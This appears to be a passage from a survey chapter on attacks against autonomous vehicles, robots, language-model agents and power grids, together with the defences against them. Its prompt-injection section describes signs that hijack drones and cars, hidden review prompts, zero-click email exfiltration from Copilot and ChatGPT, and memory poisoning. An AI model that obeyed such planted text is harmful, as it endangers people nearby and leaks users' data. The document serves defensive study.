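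Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some give each pulse a recognizable pattern, or fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make it much harder to place a false point at a chosen distance. They protect less well against flooding. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, reports that the high-frequency attack removes objects without synchronization, and that newer lidars have different weaknesses from the first generation. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as a nearly random cloud of points that contains little trace of the original scene. Software that receives only the finished points therefore has almost no information from which to reconstruct the scene.

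The change in lidar design has therefore shifted the threat from fake obstacles towards real ones that the lidar misses. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* reports that adaptive attacks still work against timing fingerprints, and moves the defence onto the chip. The lidar fires each shot with random parameters that the attacker can't predict, and measures distance only from light that carries them. Rejecting other light helps only if the genuine echo is still strong enough to detect.

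Mirrors and dark materials achieve similar effects without a laser. A mirror can redirect the lidar's pulse to another object and back. The lidar calculates position as if the light had traveled in a straight line, so it places a phantom object behind the mirror. A mirror angled so that the pulse never returns hides what is really there. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents such mirrors as a low-cost alternative to laser equipment. Flat reflective sheets on the road can also remove the normal echo from the ground, as *MirrorDrift* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. The gap looks like an obstacle's shadow, which leads some detectors to report an obstacle.

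Checking for the lidar's fingerprint does not expose a mirror attack, because the light that returns from a mirror is the lidar's own, so a defence has to examine the geometry of the points. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested such a defence in six simulated scenes at 8 km/h. The defence removed between 96.5% and 99.8% of the phantom's points, and at least 97.7% of the points it removed belonged to the phantom. It acted as soon as the phantom appeared in five scenes and took 0.6 seconds in the sixth. A car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 8 km/h but more than 8 metres at 50 km/h, so the delay would matter more in ordinary traffic. The researchers also ran the detector on nine recordings of a real mirror, adjusting only one pair of settings to suit the real sensor.

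### Pulsed light that makes a picture darker

Cameras often can't capture both the sunlit and shadowed parts of a scene well in one exposure. Many use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession, with short ones to preserve the bright areas and long ones to preserve the dark areas. The merging relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) use a flashing lamp to change the lighting during the sequence.

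When a camera combines several exposures into one image, a brief pulse of light affects them unevenly. One commercial sensor uses a short exposure of about 0.8 milliseconds and a long one of 50 milliseconds, so a very brief pulse at a random moment is about 60 times as likely to land in the long exposure as in the short one. The camera then has to merge exposures with inconsistent brightness information. Depending on the software, the result can be too bright, washed out or even too dark. The attacker needs a clear line of sight and enough light, but doesn't need to touch the camera, know how it merges exposures or match its timing exactly.

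Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a laboratory and one driver-assistance device on a parked car. They counted a frame as "extreme darkening" if it was at least 80% darker than a comparison recording. Compared with a recording under steady light, this affected 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze security camera. However, the comparison recording was brighter than a normal dark room because a lamp was lighting the scene. In one test of the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 in the dark room, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the attack's pulses. The dark room without a lamp would itself have counted as extreme darkening, since 11.2 is 84% below 68.2. The pulses mostly kept the picture as dark as it had been, so the loss compared with normal night-time operation was small.

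The Wyze camera's response is better evidence of a system-level effect. The attack switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes, tested ten times each, never did. HDR merging may not always be the cause, however, because a camera running without HDR also had frames at least 50% darker than the comparison in 27% to 30% of cases, although extreme darkening was much rarer.

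The driving test used a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot. With an object in front of the parked car, OpenPilot normally displayed a red blocked path, but under the attack it displayed no path. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by as much as 90.8%. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions and do not claim that the car would have driven wrongly.

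The lamp stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera, a distance that a car at 30 mph covers in less than a quarter of a second. In simulation the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at close range. A fixed security camera at night looks like a much easier target than a moving car.

A proposed defence checks the exposures before merging them and discards one that is inconsistent with its expected brightness. In simulation, it caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting any clean ones, and it cut the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. But the researchers corrupted only the long exposure, so they did not test the defence against several corrupted exposures at once. The prototype also took about 109 milliseconds to process each set of exposures, more than twice the 50 milliseconds available to a camera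 producing 20 frames a second.

### Tape and scratches on the sensor

An attacker who can reach a parked car can interfere with the sensor's window. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes how the attacker places a specific kind of tape over the lidar or camera. Both sensors are accessible from outside the car, and Laskov points out that owners rarely inspect them. The need for physical contact limits how many cars one person could attack. But the tape stays on the car, so unlike a roadside object it could distort every reading for a whole journey. A tracker that filters out brief errors offers little protection against a constant one.

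Scratches can have a comparable effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense stereo camera and left the other clean. This changed the estimated depth even though the scene stayed the same. The clean lens could not correct the error because a stereo camera needs both images for each distance measurement. Defences that cleaned up the image gave mixed results in the wider tests. In daylight, two of them left roughly 30% to 45% of the depth shift. At night, one contrast-enhancement method made objects appear even closer than the attack alone had, raising the shift from 32.4% to 37.8%.

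### How a false satellite position gets past the other sensors

Civilian satellite navigation signals carry no proof of who sent them. In GPS spoofing, an attacker broadcasts counterfeit signals stronger than the real ones, so the receiver locks onto them and calculates a false position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels.

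Self-driving cars usually combine the satellite position with motion sensors and a lidar locator, which compares the surroundings with a detailed map. Many engineers expected this kind of sensor fusion to defeat GPS spoofing because the other sources would outweigh the false one.

The usual method is a Kalman filter, which the previous section described as a way of tracking objects. In one dimension, it updates the estimated position x̂ from a measurement z like this:

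new x̂ = x̂ + K(z − x̂), with K = P/(P + R)

Here P is the variance (squared uncertainty) of the current estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. The difference z − x̂ is the residual, the gap between what a sensor reports and what the system expected. An outlier test typically rejects the measurement if

(z − x̂)²/(P + R) > 3.841

Suppose the satellite receiver reports an uncertainty of 10 centimetres. If the car's own estimate is uncertain by 5 centimetres, K is 0.2 and the test rejects any reading more than 22 centimetres from the expected position. A single false reading can therefore move the estimate by at most about 4 centimetres. If the car's estimate is uncertain by 50 centimetres, K rises to 0.96 and the test accepts readings up to a metre from the expected position. One false reading can then move the estimate by up to 96 centimetres, even though the attacker's signal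 is the same.

Once the filter accepts a false reading with a low reported uncertainty, it assigns a low uncertainty to the wrong position. If the lidar locator's uncertainty is 50 centimetres, its next correct reading gets a weight of less than 4% and barely corrects the estimate. A few more false readings can widen the gap until the correct lidar position fails the outlier test and is rejected. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect because the false source now dominates the estimate.

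Researchers studied Baidu Apollo's fusion software, which normally locates a car to within about 5 centimetres. For each ten-second window of a real four-minute drive, they searched for the false satellite readings that would push the position estimate furthest to one side. In 76% of the windows, the largest error they could produce was less than 0.895 metres, the distance needed to take a car off a local road. In 14%, it exceeded 2 metres. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres. Large errors were most strongly associated with uncertainty in the lidar locator and in the fusion filter's estimate at the start of the window.

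An attacker can't see inside the filter to know when these moments occur, so Shen and colleagues' attack, FusionRipper, assumes that the attacker follows the car and tracks its position. The attacker applies a small constant error until the car visibly drifts, which indicates that the filter is uncertain, and then increases the error rapidly. As in the lane-keeping attack described earlier, the controller corrects a deviation that doesn't exist, so the car moves in the opposite direction to the error.

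When the attack could last two minutes, it produced an error large enough to take the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points in each of six recordings, and large enough to put it in the opposite lane from at least 91.3%. These rates use the best settings for each recording, chosen afterwards. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rates fell to 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the opposite lane. Watching for the right moment was essential. In the recording where Shen and colleagues tested each stage of the attack alone, neither stage took the car off the road more than about 14% of the time.

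All these figures come from recorded sensor data, and no real car left the road. The attack also assumes that the receiver reports a normal level of uncertainty for the counterfeit signals. Five of the six recordings lacked the map that the lidar locator needs, so the researchers used perfect positions instead, which probably made the attack harder. Apollo was the only production-grade system they could test. Two other fusion programs were so unstable that even random false readings pushed the estimate off the road more than 95% of the time, so the attack's success against them is weak evidence of its effectiveness.

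The car's camera can often pick up lane markings that would expose the error, but Shen and colleagues note that such systems use perception to detect obstacles and leave lane position to the localization module. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) therefore proposes lane detection as a defence. Satellite spoofing doesn't affect the camera, so the system can detect the error when the camera shows the car crossing a line while the filter places it in the centre of the lane.

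More recent attacks target the lidar locator, which normally corrects a false satellite position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses laser spoofing to disrupt the matching of lidar scans. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) covers landmarks with cloth that absorbs more than 95% of the lidar's infrared light, so almost no points return from them. Its tests included recorded data, Autoware's localization module and real-world scenes. *MirrorDrift* uses moving mirrors to make the estimated position drift. Even when these attacks don't take control of the position, they can make the lidar locator less certain, which is one of the conditions that let a false satellite signal dominate the fused estimate. An attacker who combined them with satellite spoofing might not have to wait for the lidar locator to become uncertain on its own.

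### When several sensors help

Fusion protects a system when another sensor measures the same quantity, the attack doesn't reach that sensor, and the system gives its reading enough weight to change the action. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in vehicles with several sensors. A flashing lamp may hide a pedestrian from a camera, but radar and lidar can still detect that something is in the road. They can't read a speed limit or the colour of a traffic light, so the vehicle depends on the camera for those. Domeke and colleagues did not test whether fusion would suppress their attack.

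The weight a vehicle gives each sensor matters as much as the number of sensors, because a car with five sensors may in practice depend on one of them for distance. *What Would Trojans Do?* identifies lidar as a component on which the security of the whole vehicle depends. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that traces attacks through to the vehicle's behaviour, similarly concludes that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the sensor fusion and the attack persists and takes effect close to the object.

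Attackers can also create false lidar readings that do not contradict the camera. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so even a properly working camera cannot reliably expose a false lidar distance. *WARNING*, a Duke University news article on research by Pajic and colleagues, explains that false lidar points placed in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight, remain consistent with the image and can shift the car's perceived position by several metres. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack compromised six kinds of perception system, including three that combine camera and lidar, and that three specialized defences failed to detect it.

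A single manipulation can sometimes affect every measurement. Stripes on a vehicle mislead a stereo camera because both lenses see them, so adding a second stereo camera of the same design may only repeat the error. If the sensors work on different principles, the attacker may have to coordinate a separate attack on each one. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) demonstrated this in a simulation that combined infrared interference with lidar spoofing so that both sensors indicated the same false object. On a road, the two signals would have to match in position and time while the car moves, and the simulation does not show how often an attacker could achieve this. The paper, which reviews 48 studies, found that real-world testing remains limited.

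Disagreement between sensors is useful evidence of an attack, but with only two sensors it doesn't show which one is wrong. If the lidar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the car can brake for an obstacle that may not exist or continue and risk a collision. Always braking protects against hidden objects but makes false alarms easier to cause, and a false alarm may be what the attacker wants. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that estimates the probability of such disagreements, and a design that tracks objects separately for each sensor before combining the tracks. Separate tracking preserves evidence of a conflict that may be lost if the system merges the raw data early.

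## Text that a model takes as an instruction

A language model can describe its surroundings correctly and still choose a dangerous action, because it may follow text that an attacker has placed in view. This differs from an attack with false sensor readings, which misleads a system about its surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, the view from a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. The model's written reasoning included the fact that driving forward could cause a collision, but it still chose to drive forward, on the grounds that a sign on the other vehicle suggested this was safe.

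### Instructions and data in the same stream

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an assistant that answers questions about email, the sequence might contain the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of several messages. Markers can show where each part starts, but the model processes all the parts in the same way and has learned which ones to follow only from examples.

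*StruQ* (2024) compares this problem to one that databases had. Programs used to combine a database command and a visitor's input in a single string, so suitably worded input could become part of the command. Prepared statements solved the problem by sending the command and the data separately. Most language models still receive instructions and data together in a single string.

A vision-language model has the same weakness with pictures. An encoder turns the image into vectors of the same kind as those that represent the prompt, and the language model combines the two:

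output = L(V(image), T(prompt))

The words on a photographed sign enter through the image encoder and the operator's instructions enter through the component that turns the prompt into vectors, but the language model processes them together. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that words in a scene don't reliably show who put them there. A sign that reads "turn right" might lead a car around a roadblock, point to a car park or send the car off a cliff. A car that ignored every sign would resist the attack but couldn't drive safely.

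*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instruction into the prompt, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides it in a document, email or web page that the model later reads. System manipulation mostly uses the indirect form, since the attacker is usually not the system's user.

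Planted text becomes a system-level attack only when outsiders can place it where the system will look, the model reads it during a task, and the system acts on the model's output without review. If a chatbot reads a web page containing planted text but can only display a summary, the harm depends on what the reader does next.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for finding signs that a vision-language model will follow. Burbano and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In the first, a drone that must make an emergency landing chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. In the second, a drone running a program called CloudTrack searches for a police car, and the attacker labels an ordinary car so that the drone follows it. The third uses DriveLM, a driving agent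 that answers a series of questions about six camera views and then picks an action such as braking or turning left. A sign might make the car move towards pedestrians.

The attacker can query the model and knows the task prompt, but cannot see the model's parameters. CHAI first optimises the wording. A second language model proposes short phrases, the software tries each one on a set of images, and the results guide the next proposal. CHAI then optimises appearance, searching for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and, in two of the tasks, background colour. The aim is to find a sign s that maximises

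Σ 1[f(p, Iᵢ + s) = target], summed over the images Iᵢ

where f is the model, p is the task prompt, Iᵢ + s is an image with the sign in it, and each term is 1 if the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Because the sum covers many images, the search favours signs that work from different viewpoints. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a separate sign for each landing image, success on those images rose to 84%, but it fell to 48% on new ones.

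The headline success rates, which UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) repeats, are 68.1% for drone landing, 95.5% for aerial tracking and 81.8% for driving. The current paper's detailed results for GPT-4o differ slightly, at 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking. The wording mattered most. In the landing task, optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for well-chosen words in plain colours and 72.8% for the full method. The researchers can't fully explain why appearance makes such a difference once the words are legible.

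The signs were also tested on images the search had not used. The second model was InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a vehicle's own hardware.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, CHAI sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

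The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway. InternVL did so a third of the time in the driving task, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

All these figures are model-level results because they count a model's answers to separate images. The strongest system-level evidence comes from a simulated drone that flew and landed according to the model's decisions. It had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the other roof diverted it in 92% of runs. The runs replayed one flight path over one pair of roofs, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere. This attack changes the decision itself, so fewer later stages can correct it than in the stop-sign attacks, which had to get past a tracker and a planner.

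Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs physically by driving a miniature car indoors. They placed a sign either on a vehicle blocking the car's path or to one side, and photographed the scene from the car under different lighting. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of photographs with the sign on the vehicle and 92.5% with the sign to the side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4%. Printed signs therefore work despite poor light and camera distortion, but no test used a production vehicle, which might combine a language model with radar, emergency braking and other controls.

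Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) still listed only GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B when they presented the work at a conference, and the optimised signs do not appear to have a published test on newer models. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and newer models with simpler text in a corner of the image. GPT-5 followed misleading text in none of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.5% and GPT-4o in 8.0%. Because CHAI's signs work well on GPT-4o despite its low rate in this test, GPT-5's score is weak evidence of how it would respond to an optimised sign. GPT-5 also acted on helpful text, such as a warning, in only 3.7% of cases, so it seems to have ignored text in images rather than judged it correctly.

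Even plain notes can redirect a robot arm. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 different notes beside baskets for sorting fruit and vegetables, and asked three models to plan the arm's next move from a photograph. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. When the operator's command spelled out the full sorting rule, the notes' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, perhaps because a note could then claim to change the rule.

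In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. A monitor could use such explanations to catch some attacks before the arm moves. But the tests used still images, and Samarakoon and colleagues did not measure whether the arm would have completed the wrong action.

### Planted text in office and software work

Office software often meets all three conditions, because anyone can send an email and an assistant that searches a mailbox will read it. EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how such an email can leak data without the victim having to click anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker's email contained text that Copilot followed when it retrieved the message. Copilot then collected data from the organisation's files and encoded it in a request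 to an outside address, where the attacker could read it.

*EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production language model system. "Real-world" here means the attack worked on a real product, though researchers carried it out under controlled conditions. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

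*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that leaked data only if the user clicked a link. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into the link in invisible characters, which made the leak harder for the user to notice and prevent. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the feature find sensitive messages, add their contents to a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored only its staff's browsers and computers might not have detected it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

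A coding agent in a software build process can also act on planted text. Suppose a project uses an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone can file, and lets it run commands and use the credentials that publish new releases. If the agent follows an instruction planted in a report, it might change the code or reveal the credentials, and everyone who installs the next release could receive the attacker's version. The same text could do much less harm if the agent could only label reports. Approval steps and limits on actions matter because the severity of the attack depends on the agent's permissions as well as on how readily its model follows planted text.

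Screening systems are vulnerable because the person under assessment supplies the text. In peer review, some reviewers ask a language model to assess a manuscript, and some authors hide instructions for that model in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three included a detailed outline of the review that the model should write. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) explains that the hidden text was often white or too small for a human reader to notice.

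The existence of these prompts doesn't show that they worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one on a language model and found that the model ignored the request to leave out negative points. The model wrote a positive review, but it had also done so without the hidden text, so the test could not show any effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites more carefully designed experiments in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of reported weaknesses across several review systems.

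A higher rating from the model changes the outcome only if it influences the reviewer who submits the report and then the editor who decides. A reviewer who copies the model's text without reading the paper removes one of these checks. Deleting hidden text would not solve the problem, because authors can also influence the model with visible prose. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points.

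### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

An assistant with a memory feature keeps facts and preferences between conversations, so one planted sentence can affect later answers. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using this to promote themselves. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

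Requests of this kind are poisoning in the wide sense used here. Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct ones, from 31 companies, in links they saw in email traffic over 60 days. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and all were real businesses rather than criminal groups. Free software was available for adding the buttons.

Microsoft did not measure how often the attempts succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot. The harms Microsoft describes, such as a company signing a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. They also require a person to act on the recommendation, although someone who has forgotten clicking the button would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Deleting the saved memory should remove the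 lasting influence, which is easier than retraining a model on clean data. Planted text can also spread without a memory feature, for instance when an agent reads a poisoned post in its feed.

### Filters and training

A filter checks text for planted instructions before the model reads it, or checks for suspicious actions afterwards. Developers can add a filter without changing the model, but one that removes harmless text can leave an agent without information it needs.

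*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how defences affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking, travel planning and office work while reading text planted to divert them. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 60.9% of its tasks without a defence but only 32.0% with an injection detector. Two milder defences raised the rate, to 69.9% for repeating the user's request and 66.2% for spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. Some planted text overwrites information that the task requires, such as the details of a bill to be paid, which lowers these scores somewhat even when the agent resists the attack.

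Training aims to make the model treat instructions and data differently. In *StruQ*, the application supplies the two as separate inputs, and the model learns to follow only the instruction part. A related method, the instruction hierarchy, gives different priorities to messages from the developer, the user and outside tools. Because both methods rely on learned behaviour, they only make the model less likely to treat data as a command, whereas a prepared database statement prevents an entry from becoming one.

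Small failure rates matter when the attacker can keep trying. If a planted message succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has an independent chance of getting through, a defence that stops 99% of attack messages would let at least one of 100 through about 63% of the time. A real attacker may succeed more often by learning from each failure.

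Filters and training have performed poorly in tests against such adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), that study bypassed 12 defences using automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort, and a separate study bypassed all eight defences it tested against indirect prompt injection. Blocking most attacks on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a defence offers protection. Filters and training can still stop crude attempts, such as the stock phrases in the manuscripts.

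### Separating the plan from the data

A third approach limits what planted text can change if the model follows it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 for language models that use tools.

CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request but not the outside data, and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and returns pieces of information for the program to use, but it cannot call tools. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send meeting notes to Anna at the address in her last email. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the notes. If the email contains text telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may take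 that text as an instruction, but the program has no step that forwards a mailbox.

The attacker could still change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data passed to them. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or blocks the call. A policy might block sending confidential notes to an address taken from an outsider's email. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, provided someone has written a suitable policy.

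Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. But *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, and reports that with one of them Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 63.2% without a defence. The same defence reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%, and that of attacks AutoDojo generated adaptively from 34.7% to 0.3%. The adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones against the undefended model, so they were not a very demanding test.

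The loss probably depends on how well the planning model can write a complete program before it has seen the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at programming and planning. The paper also extends the method to systems in which several agents exchange messages. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, in addition to CaMeL's checks at each tool call.

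Some of the earlier attacks would succeed even with perfect separation. In peer review, the attacker wants to change the assessment itself, so a quarantined model could return an inflated rating without calling any tool. The "Summarize with AI" buttons are even harder to stop, because their text arrives as the user's request, which CaMeL trusts. An assistant would need to recognise that the text came from a link and not from the user.

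Road signs pose a different problem because a driving system has to let some outside text change its plan. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by masking all text in the image, but a robot with that defence can't read labels. Chang and colleagues instead used one model to extract the text from a scene, a second to judge whether to follow it, and a third to plan the action. With GPT-5, the system acted on 97.0% of helpful messages, up from 3.7%, and still followed no misleading ones. The judging step was essential. With extraction alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, while the full system reduced this to 0.7%. But unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the judge is a language model that processes the attacker's text, so a better-worded sign might mislead it.

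## False measurements in power grids and industrial plants

Software that runs a power grid can check meter readings against each other, because meters on the same network measure related quantities. Engineers have used such comparisons to catch faulty meters since about 1970, so an attacker who wants false readings to change how a grid or plant operates usually has to get them past a test. The oldest tests don't use machine learning, but they fail for a reason that also applies to learned forecasts, alarms and controllers.

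### How a control centre estimates the state of a grid

Operators need to know the state of the whole network, which in the simplest model means the voltage angle at each bus (a junction where lines, generators and customers connect). The difference in angle between two buses determines how much power flows along the line between them. Meters report power flows to the control centre, and software works backwards to the angles that best explain the readings. Engineers call this state estimation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the standard linear version:

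z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is the meters' random error. H is a matrix with one row per meter, which gives the reading that each state would produce. It follows from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid normally has many more meters than unknowns, and the software chooses the estimate x̂ that fits all the readings best:

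x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values calculated from the estimate. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software reports that some of the data are bad. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, the operator can set the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms, such as 5%.

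Suppose three buses are joined in a triangle, and x₁ and x₂ are the angles at the first two, measured relative to the third. In suitable units, the meters on the three lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the true state is (0.5, 0.3), perfect meters read 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an attacker raises the first reading to 0.6, no pair of angles fits all three readings exactly. With equal weights, the best fit is about (0.567, 0.333), which leaves each reading off by 0.033 and gives a residual of length 0.058.

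The meters' normal accuracy determines whether this triggers an alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the readings if the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, but accepts them if it is 0.05. The software also can't identify which meter is wrong, because all three readings are off by the same amount.

### False data that leave the residual unchanged

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who changes several meters consistently can avoid this test altogether. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some list of errors c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

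(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, but the residual does not change. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones also pass, however large c is.

In the triangle, an attacker who wants to raise x₁ by 0.1 sets c = (0.1, 0), which gives a = (0.1, 0, 0.1). The meters now read 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the estimate (0.6, 0.3) fits them with zero residual. The estimated flow on the third line has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. If that line's limit is 0.25, the operator might cut generation to relieve an overload that doesn't exist. An attacker could also hide a real overload by reversing the signs.

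The attacker must know H and be able to alter the right readings, either at the meters or on the way to the estimator. Power companies usually keep the network's configuration secret, although Liu and colleagues point out that a commercial mapping system already covered every power plant and major substation in North America. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) relaxes Liu and colleagues' assumptions by addressing attackers who lack the network's electrical parameters and by using the more accurate nonlinear model of power flow.

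Protected meters limit which errors the attacker can introduce. If the first meter in the triangle is secure, the attacker can't change x₁ but can still shift x₂ through the other two meters. If only the third is secure, the attacker can raise both angles together, since their difference stays the same. Securing any two meters blocks the attack. In general, blocking the attack requires enough protected meters to determine the whole state by themselves, which takes at least n. In a standard test network with 300 buses, that means at least 299 of the 1,122 meters.

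An attacker who can freely choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues tested five networks with 9 to 300 buses and found an undetectable attack in each that changed only four meters. Four were enough because each bus connects to only a few others, though the resulting error would not necessarily be useful to the attacker. Changing one chosen angle without changing the others took up to 40 meters in the largest network, but typically no more than 10. Attackers limited to a random 30% of the meters could construct some attack about 60% of the time in the 300-bus network and 10% of the time in the 118-bus network.

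Liu and colleagues' experiments produced a false estimate but did not simulate how the operator's software would respond to it. Their warning about blackouts is based on the fact that later control decisions use the estimate, but an arbitrary error in one angle may not affect those decisions.

State estimation is classical statistics, and its matrix H isn't learned from data, so the attack doesn't exploit a weakness in machine learning. It is still relevant to learned components because a consistency test can't catch false inputs that are consistent with one another. The relationships in a learned model are harder to write down, so an attacker has to discover them by querying the model, training a copy or recording normal operation.

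### Weather data and the demand forecast

Grid operators forecast demand a day ahead to decide which power plants to start. Many forecasting models use temperature data from outside weather services, so an attacker can influence the schedule by altering that data, without access to any meters. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, used a simulation based on Swiss demand to trace the effects of such an attack from the weather data to the power plants.

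The researchers trained three kinds of neural network to forecast electricity demand, using demand records and weather forecasts from 2015 to 2017. The attacker did not know the models' parameters. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute model and assumed that whatever misled it would also mislead the real one. In the other, the attacker queried the real model with slightly different temperatures to find which changes affected the forecast most. When the attacker could alter each temperature by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit, the average forecast error rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Ordinary weather forecasts can also be off by a few degrees, but their errors don't all push the demand forecast in the same direction.

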